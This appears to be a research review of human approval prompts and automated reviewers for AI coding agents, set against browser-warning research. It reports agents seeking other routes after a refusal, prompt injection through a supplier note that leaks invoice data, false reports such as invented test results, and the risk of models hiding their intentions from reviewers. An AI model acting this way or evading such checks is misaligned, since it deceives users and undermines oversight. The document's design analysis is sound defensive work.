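Someone who heeds a browser warning usually closes the page and goes elsewhere, but refusing an agent's request holds up the user's own work. We should therefore expect people to refuse requests less readily than they leave websites. The experiments may understate this reluctance. In Yan's simulated day, people in the per-action group got all 18 prompts regardless of what they refused, so refusing never stopped the simulation.

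Refusing a request may not stop the agent either, because agents look for another way to finish the task. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that a user who refuses may object to the agent reading one password file, or to any approach that needs the password. An ordinary "deny" button doesn't distinguish between these objections.

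An agent's second attempt is often better than its first. Cursor's reviewer explains each block to the agent, which can often narrow the action or avoid the risky step. But a second attempt can also be as bad as the first. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports involving a gap between an agent's file tools and its shell commands. In some, an agent that could not read a file with one could still read it with the other.

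Suppose a user refuses a certain kind of dangerous request 60% of the time, and the agent tries three equally dangerous routes. If the three decisions are independent, the user stops all of them only 22% of the time (0.6³). Users are probably more alert after the first refusal, so the true figure should be higher, but a catch rate based on single requests can still overstate the protection. The browser findings are too optimistic on this point because a browser doesn't try another route after the user closes a page.

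### New text in a familiar box

A browser shows nearly the same warning every time, while an agent's prompt usually contains a different command. This variation might slow habituation. In the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, students whose warning kept changing rejected far more risky apps at the end than students whose warning stayed the same.

But those warnings changed in appearance, whereas an agent's prompts mostly keep the same box, buttons and usual answer, with only the text changing. The pop-up experiments by Bravo-Lillo, Busse and their colleagues are a closer match, because a new instruction appeared in a familiar box. After 20 plain pop-ups, about four in five people missed it. The comparison is a little unfair to agents, since the text in those pop-ups had never changed before, whereas a developer knows that the next command will be different.

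Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used prompts from real coding sessions, so the commands varied. Testers who met the dangerous command later were still less likely to catch it. Hasty testers may account for some of that decline, but the result is no evidence that varied text protects people. The developer who told Salerno and colleagues about no longer caring also described the requests as "similar", although they were almost certainly not identical.

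The text of approval prompts varies more than that of browser warnings, which may slow habituation slightly but makes its consequences worse. A browser user who has thought once about an expired certificate on a familiar site can reuse that decision the next day, because the warning means much the same thing. But a developer who approves the fortieth command because the first thirty-nine were fine is reusing a decision about different commands.

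### Facts outside the prompt

In the earlier invoice example, the user wanted the auditor to get only totals, but the agent followed instructions planted in a supplier's note and put full invoice rows in `report.csv`. When the agent then asked to send the file, nothing in the request looked wrong.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a permitted step completes a forbidden workflow. In a local violation, such as a transfer to a banned recipient, the problem is visible in the request itself. To test how much the missing facts mattered, they varied the information each group saw. People approved 55% of unsafe requests with a short description, 43% when they also saw the action's exact details, and 32.5% when they also saw the original instruction and a log of the earlier steps.

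Missing facts therefore seem to explain a good part of the failure, though each group had only 20 people. But even with everything on the screen, people approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations and 10 of 40 local ones. The log also made the task feel harder, raising the average workload score from 27 to 44 out of 100, and these people had only 12 requests to review.

For coding agents, the missing fact is often what a command will do, as with the build command that runs a hidden script. Different commands can also have the same effect, so a user who has learned to watch for `rm` may not recognise that `find -delete` removes files. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but didn't mark the symbol as part of a name, so the computer treated it as the home directory and deleted that instead. A user who knew about the file might have thought the command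 was right.

Browser users lacked facts too, but the browser could steer them towards leaving the page. An agent's maker has no equally safe answer to recommend.

Having users swipe across a pop-up or changing its colours helped when the fact they needed to decide was on the screen, but neither would show the user where the rows in `report.csv` came from.

### Who writes the description

A browser's warning about a suspicious website comes from the browser, but the description in an agent's approval prompt may come from the same model that proposed the action. Even if the model isn't deceptive, its description will probably repeat any misunderstanding it has of the task, as when Claude Code proposed `terraform destroy` to Grigorev without mentioning that the list of what to destroy had changed.

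Agents' accounts of their past actions give some idea of how unreliable their descriptions can be. Zhong and colleagues studied how agents reacted after damaging or leaking files. Where the reaction was known, 68% carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and another 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results. One reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. These reports are about failures, so they can't show how often an ordinary prompt misdescribes an action.

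Salerno and colleagues found that 62.6% of the practitioners they surveyed had doubts about what agents said they were doing. But general doubt doesn't help much with a particular prompt unless the user has another source to check it against. Yan's participants saw neutral descriptions that stated the data, recipient or amount involved, so the 60% of overreach they blocked may be close to a best case.

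Cookie banners are the closest older parallel to agent approvals, because the party that needs a "yes" also words the question. Websites profit from the answer, while an agent's description may mislead only by mistake, but in both cases the user relies on that party's description of the choice. Browser warnings come from a fairly neutral source, so research on them is again too optimistic a guide to agent approvals.

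### What users know about their own task

So far the comparison has been mostly unfavourable to agents. The strongest point in favour of approval prompts is that users know what they asked for. Wang and colleagues argue that some of this knowledge never reaches the model, so even a perfect model could not work it out. Browser users have no comparable advantage, because knowing why they want to visit a site doesn't help them judge whether someone is intercepting the connection.

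In Yan's study, people in the per-action group were ten times as likely to refuse an action that went beyond the task as one that the task required, although nothing on the screen distinguished the two. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

This advantage has limits. Users can compare an action with their intentions only if they understand the action, which was the problem with the invoices and the hidden script. They may also judge whether an action seems helpful instead of whether they asked for it, as most of Yan's participants did with the phone call to the airport.

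A yes-or-no question about a command may also be a poor way to find out what someone wants. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stops on its own, it most often does so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stops to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time, and to get approval or confirmation 11% of the time. Users can answer the first two kinds of question from what they already know. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting agents clarify vague or incomplete requests through interaction raised their success by up to 74%.

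### When a mistake can be undone

A patient may die if a nurse misses a true alarm, whereas a developer who approves a bad edit can often restore the file from Git, which keeps earlier versions of a project. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, which suggests that most mistaken approvals do little harm.

Whether reading is worthwhile then depends on how long the damage takes to repair. Suppose one action in a thousand does damage, and a user spends 8 seconds on each prompt and stops 60% of the damaging actions, much as in Yan's experiment. The user reads for 2.2 hours per damaging action, which comes to 3.7 hours for each one stopped. If the average repair takes less than 3.7 hours, the user would save time by approving everything and fixing the damage afterwards. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers and the same reading speed, the average repair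 would have to take more than 16 hours for reading to save time.

In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of cases were beyond recovery and another 29% took substantial effort to put right. These shares are compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, which covers all actions and not only those that caused harm bad enough for someone to report. But the few irreversible actions matter most, and they include some that change nothing on the user's computer. Leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys, which a backup can't undo, made up 17% of the cases.

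Undoing a mistake also requires someone to notice it. Most users in these reports noticed at once, but 10% found out later and 8% apparently never did. (The last group is probably too small here, since people seldom report harm they haven't noticed.)

Most agent actions can be undone, so findings about warnings in hospitals and cockpits are a weaker guide to them. If a project has good backups, it is tolerable for users to catch few of the bad file edits. The findings remain just as worrying for the small share of actions that nobody can reverse.

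### Correcting course and taking responsibility

A browser warning has one job, but a pause in an agent's work can serve several. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene while an agent is working:

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than they had asked | 51% |
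| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The top three reasons are about getting the work done properly. Catch rates from experiments that plant a dangerous command and count refusals therefore understate the value of a pause. They don't include, for example, the afternoon a user saves by noticing that the agent is rewriting the wrong module.

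Per-action prompts may not provide this benefit. Wu and colleagues asked about interventions in general, and 57% of their respondents said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed, which they can do without a prompt. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a system for adjusting how often a coding agent consults its user, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of their own code, which is a reason to stay involved. But 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, which would come much less often than per-command prompts.

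An approval also creates a record of who agreed. That may be useful in a company, because people who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to check it more carefully. Yet 46% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Half said they sometimes approved agents' code without fully understanding it because rewriting it would take too long. If people can't judge the action, the prompt shifts blame to them without reducing the danger. Cookie banners have the same problem, which a catch rate doesn't measure.

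### The case that the comparison misleads

One argument against using the older research as a guide is that browser warnings improved. Wang and colleagues note that some people wanted to abolish certificate warnings because users ignored them, but many more people complied after researchers redesigned them. On this view, the older research shows that bad prompts fail, and agents' prompts are still at an early stage. Users of agents can also recognise what they didn't ask for, an advantage browser users never had.

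People also sometimes exaggerate how often older warnings failed. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them, but the study they cite is about analysts in security operations centres, whose job is to handle alarms. Akhawe and Felt measured two click-through rates in ordinary browsing, and both were lower.

"Fatigue" may be the wrong diagnosis, because Anthropic's testers caught so little even early in their sessions. Halving the number of prompts would still leave some users not knowing what `~/` means.

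I find this last argument the most persuasive of the three, but it doesn't rescue per-action approval.

It changes the explanation for the failure but not the low catch rate. The comparison with Chrome's redesign is also weaker than it looks, because the redesign worked mainly by steering people towards the safe choice and barely improved their understanding.

### The case that it understates the problem

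Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Unlike a browser warning, which leaves the browsing to the user, a coding agent takes over the coding, so a developer who relies on one for a year may become worse at reading the commands it proposes.

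An agent's user is trying to finish a task and has to supervise the agent along the way, whereas an airline pilot or a refinery operator is there to supervise the system. Each careful check delays the result the user wants.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train models partly on signals from users, and may count an approval as a sign of success. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even more careless. A company that trained on the testers' clicks in Anthropic's experiment would have counted most of the dangerous commands as acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that agents might learn to exploit weak review deliberately. Browser warnings carry much less risk of this kind, because a certificate error doesn't adapt to the person reading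 it.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, they argue, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Wu and colleagues' survey somewhat supports their argument. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't guarantee care, though the survey can't show whether developers learned of the problems before or after they began approving actions this way.

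The evidence for the individual steps is uneven. Automation researchers have long worried about loss of practice, but the brain measurements that Mitchell and colleagues cite come from people writing essays with a chatbot, a very different task from approving shell commands. They present the feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. A company could also break the loop by not treating approvals as proof that an action was right. A test for lost skill would need to follow the same users for months and periodically check whether they can still recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic's experiment covered single sessions, so the 17% its testers caught at the start would already reflect any skill they had lost beforehand.

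## Which approval designs does the evidence support?

Per-action approval produces many prompts, few of them about dangerous actions, and the prompts often leave out facts that people need. A designer can work on any of these faults, but the new design is safer only if people then refuse more of the dangerous actions. Several studies of new designs measure time or users' preferences instead. Both matter because people switch off prompts that annoy them, but a quick, popular design may not prevent any more harm.

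### Asking at better moments

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent should pause for its user to check its progress. An early check can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it, but every check takes time. They used a model to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time, including the time people need to find a mistake and the agent needs to redo the work.

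In one of their tasks, an agent fills an online shopping cart in eight steps of 20 seconds each and gets each step right 87.5% of the time. The chance of a mistake in the first four steps is 41% (1 − 0.875⁴). Catching one at that point saves the 80 seconds the agent would waste on the remaining four steps. The average saving is 33 seconds (0.41 × 80), so a check that takes less time than that is worthwhile, even before counting the time people save by having fewer steps to search for the mistake.

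The researchers tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it. Nearly all of the benefit came from tasks where the mistake happened early, which took about 29% less time. When the mistake happened late, the extra checks made the task about 4.5% longer.

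This is good evidence of efficiency but not of protection from harm. The agent could fix its mistakes, such as picking the wrong ingredient, by redoing the step. In a survey afterwards, 83% of participants agreed that the checks helped prevent harmful errors, but the experiment included no harmful errors. It also had no group that approved every action. The result therefore supports adding a few checks to an agent that never asks for approval, and only indirectly supports removing checks from one that asks constantly.

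A schedule that minimises time would include the fewest checks on the most reliable agents, even if their rare mistakes were disastrous. If the shopping agent got 99.9% of its steps right, the same check would save an average of 0.3 seconds. But if a mistake destroyed 40 hours of work, a check that prevented the loss would save an average of almost ten minutes. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding such losses to the model and making checks compulsory for high-stakes actions. These checks would have to come before the action, whereas those in their experiment came after the steps were finished.

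Some companies already decide when to ask for approval based on what is at stake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. It also mentions work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to wear users out with approval requests. Limiting the number of prompts would help against such attacks, provided the agent stopped when it reached the limit.

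### Approving a plan

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, but this is weak evidence of caution because they may prefer a different software library or want the work in smaller pieces. Someone could reject half of all plans over taste and still approve every plan that contained a harmful step. To measure caution, researchers would have to plant harmful steps in some plans and see whether people rejected those plans more often.

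*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, with varying involvement in planning and execution. People's changes fixed some flawed plans but made some good ones worse. Plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong, and involvement did not make their trust more accurate. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions.

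Reading a plan carefully can't reveal a danger that isn't in it. The developer in the cleanup example might have approved a plan to delete leftover folders. That plan would have been fine, but one item in one command was dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan faithfully described what the agent would do.

Plan approval is therefore best at catching a misunderstood request before the agent spends an hour on it. Something else has to check that the agent's commands stay within the plan.

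### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that tells the user what the action will amount to. In the invoice example, it explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. Above this, it quotes the user's original instruction to send only totals, and it links each claim to the logged steps that support it. The researchers compared it with a conventional prompt and with a log that gave exactly the same facts in order of time:

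| | Conventional prompt | Plain log | Consequence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Workload score (out of 100) | 27.3 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

This is the best evidence that a different prompt can improve people's decisions about agents. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and it is uncertain whether arranging them also helped. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence prompt than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

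The consequence prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the conventional one, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare unsafe requests are. If the prompt always cut unsafe approvals by 31 percentage points, as it did here, people would spend about nine extra minutes for each additional unsafe request they stopped when one request in ten is unsafe, and about 15 hours when one in a thousand is. A detailed prompt makes most sense once something else has removed most of the harmless requests.

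Software can also act on the same evidence without asking anyone. When the monitor behind the consequence prompt could block actions itself, one agent's unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with planted instructions, and another's fell from 58 to 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

### Rules that people write in advance

A standing rule lets people decide before they are tired or in a hurry. One group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Another group decided on every action, and a third decided only on those that a model had passed on to them:

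| | Every action | User's own rules | Model screens first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Share of prompts about overreach | 39% | 52% | 70% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% | 53.9% |
| Total time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 129 seconds | 120 seconds |

The rules gave so little protection mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions at prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and their "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

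Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. A rule against spending money, for example, would have blocked the airport ride the user needed. But in the simulation, every attempt to read private information was overreach, and 23 of the 35 people with rules still chose to decide case by case.

This explains why the rules didn't improve on per-action approval, but not why they did worse. People with rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw at prompts, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Some of this gap could be because "never" rules had already blocked actions that people felt strongly about. But even counting the blocked actions, 60% of all overreach went ahead in the group with rules. Perhaps people felt they had already taken precautions, though the experiment can't show this. Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules after the initial random assignment, but the result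 was much the same without them.

People whose prompts were screened by the model blocked slightly less overreach than people who saw every prompt, though the difference was small enough to be chance. This is a reason to doubt that making prompts more relevant is enough. But overreach was common in both groups. Screening might affect people's responses more in everyday work, where it could raise the share of dangerous prompts from one in a thousand to one in ten.

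### Permissions with narrower limits

An ordinary "always allow" button may cover everything a tool can do, so permission to search one folder can also cover the rest of the computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a tool that offers narrower choices. It classifies each action by what the agent accesses, where the output goes, how sensitive the data are, and what the action does. If a user allows the agent to read anything in `/project/sales/`, it can keep reading there without a prompt, but it has to ask again before searching `/home/` or deleting a file.

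In a study with 16 people, participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary buttons. ConLeash let 41.9% of actions through based on earlier permissions, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. These results measure convenience. On safety, Li and colleagues report that ConLeash recognised 99.4% of the steps in a benchmark that should have led to a prompt or a block. But a prompt prevents harm only if the user refuses the step, and they don't report how often people refused harmful steps.

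ConLeash should at least keep the number of prompts manageable. The researchers replayed 50 real sessions, in which 291 of 1,435 actions went beyond what the user had already allowed. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, or fewer than six per session. Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped only 6. The comparison is of little use for judging safety, because the reviewer screens for dangerous actions and most of these may have been harmless.

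Users can also give ConLeash prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending a tax form to anyone, and no later click can override them. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote. These prohibitions avoid the main weakness of Yan's rules because ConLeash never asks a tired user to reconsider them. But ConLeash could not interpret prohibitions as vague as "don't touch my photos", and it can't limit a permission to a single day.

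Simple rules also work better when they are narrow. In its Codex documentation, OpenAI recommends allowing a specific command such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, and advises against allowing every command that begins with `python`. If harmless actions keep needing review, OpenAI recommends correcting the sandbox's limits first.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer withholds prompts much as an airliner withholds minor alerts during take-off, but the reviewer uses a model to judge each action, while the airliner follows a fixed list of conditions. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its reviewer than without it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 2026, interactive sessions started with Anthropic's reviewer switched on for every type of subscription.

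People can't refuse what they never see, so safety depends on how much the reviewer misses. The two companies have published these results:

| Test | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: 52 real cases of excess initiative | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026: commands planted for paid testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, August 2026: attacks written by outside specialists | 7% |
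| OpenAI, April 2026: artificial cases of excess initiative | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026: artificial cases of prompt injection | 0.7% |

The two reviewers can't be ranked because the cases differ too much in difficulty. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Its 7% was 12% before it strengthened its reviewer, partly by studying some of the same attacks. But about half of the earlier misses also disappeared in a set of previously unseen attacks. OpenAI's 0.7% excludes attempts to delete or tamper with data. Including them raises the rate to 9.8%, although OpenAI thinks most of the misses were not very serious.

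In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, its reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know better than any model what they agreed to, so it makes sense to ask them when an action looks dangerous and their consent is unclear. If prompts appeared only then, they would be rare and users would be able to answer them.

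Asking a person about everything that looks dangerous would bring back many of the false alarms. Anthropic's reviewer starts with a fast, strict filter, which on its own missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases but flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage rechecks what the filter flagged, which cuts wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, sending everything the filter flagged to a person would produce about 86 prompts per thousand actions, only one of them about a dangerous action.

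Both products bring in a person when the reviewer keeps refusing. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. These limits address the risk that an agent might try one dangerous route after another until a tired user approves one. Codex users can overrule a refusal, but this allows only one more attempt at that exact action, and the reviewer checks it again.

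Neither company treats its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving some commands. They also warn that the reviewer isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

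A reviewer that only reads commands has another weakness, because a command may run code that does something unexpected. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of tasks. The request and the command were identical in both, but in one task the program also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. A model that read the conversation and the command stopped much of the harm, but because it could not tell the two tasks apart, it also blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless ones.

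The researchers' system, Caper, runs the command first, in an isolated container without network access, and gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. When the model predicted the effects instead of observing them, it prevented about as much harm but still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

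Some harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and 62.7% with Claude Code's reviewer. The second figure isn't the product's real error rate, because the researchers had replaced its usual model and built the tasks to hide the danger. Caper can't undo a sent email, so it has to block outside connections while it tests a command. A malicious program could also run harmlessly during the test and do its damage later.

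A report of effects might help people as much as it helps a model. If the container held a copy of the home directory, the report for the cleanup command would list deletions throughout it, and the developer could see the problem without knowing what `~/` means.

### People who are rarely asked

With a good automated reviewer, a developer might go for days without a prompt, but this need not make them worse at recognising danger when one appears. The prevalence effect depends on the share of prompts that are dangerous, so removing harmless prompts should weaken it. Chrome's users also kept heeding its redesigned certificate warning at the same rate for months, although most saw at most one a month.

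People are also mostly right to trust the actions the reviewer allows. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the reviewer misses 11% of those, only about one in 9,000 of the actions it allows is dangerous. Nobody could usefully watch for something that rare, so sandboxes and backups have to limit the damage from the actions it misses.

The bigger worry is that people lose track of the agent's work. Someone who hasn't followed what the agent did over the previous three days will find it hard to judge a prompt about a live database. To counter this and the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and rotation between tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reserving some decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills. Neither recommendation comes with measurements of how well it works.

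Practice has to include some dangerous actions, so keeping routine prompts for practice would make little sense. Approving a hundred file searches doesn't teach people to recognise a dangerous deletion, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught less after many prompts.

### Planted tests

Airports have used a form of this practice for years. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then reveals that the threat was fake once the screener has responded. Screeners therefore see apparent threats much more often than real ones, and managers can measure how many of the fake threats screeners catch.

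A coding tool could likewise test users by displaying a dangerous command that the agent never proposed and blocking it from running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests replaying near misses in this way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a user who misses a test could take a break, switch tasks or get more training. The best reason to expect a benefit comes from research on visual search, where frequent targets with feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms. That research used simple pictures, which are easier to judge than shell commands.

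Planted tests would far outnumber real dangers, by 20 to 1 if one prompt in 50 is a test and one in 1,000 is a real danger, so people might conclude that any alarming command is probably a test. This would do little harm as long as the right response to both is the same and the tool reveals a test only after the person responds. It would be a problem if people stopped caring whether they answered correctly, so a missed test should have some consequence, even if only an immediate explanation of what the command would have done.

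The results would also be a poor measure of any one person. If someone refuses 12 of 20 planted commands, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, and at one test in 50 prompts, those 20 tests would take 1,000 prompts. A company would learn more by pooling results across a team. Pooling would also reduce the risk, raised by Mitchell and colleagues, that employers might use this kind of monitoring to judge individual employees.

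Airports have an advantage over software companies because looking for weapons is a screener's job, while a developer is trying to finish something else and may get irritated enough to switch the tests off.

### Enforced delays

A designer can also keep the "approve" button inactive for a few seconds. This should prevent slips of the finger, like the one that made a Cursor user lose their home directory, and it makes the fastest reflexive clicks impossible. But people can look at another window during the delay, and forcing people to slow down did not reduce misses in Wolfe's visual search experiments. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people decided about five seconds faster with the consequence prompt than with the log, without approving more unsafe requests. Extra time is of little use to people who don't have the facts, whereas making them swipe across a pop-up's key text at least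 directed their attention to it.

Delays add little waiting if prompts are rare. A five-second delay on each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would add an hour. The automated reviewer left only three cases for the user, so delaying only those would add 15 seconds. With so little waiting, a delay is worth trying on serious requests even though the evidence for it is weak.

For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a countdown after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This saves the user a click, and a user who misses the countdown can undo the action later. It would be a bad safeguard for a home directory, because a destructive command would run if the developer was away from the computer.
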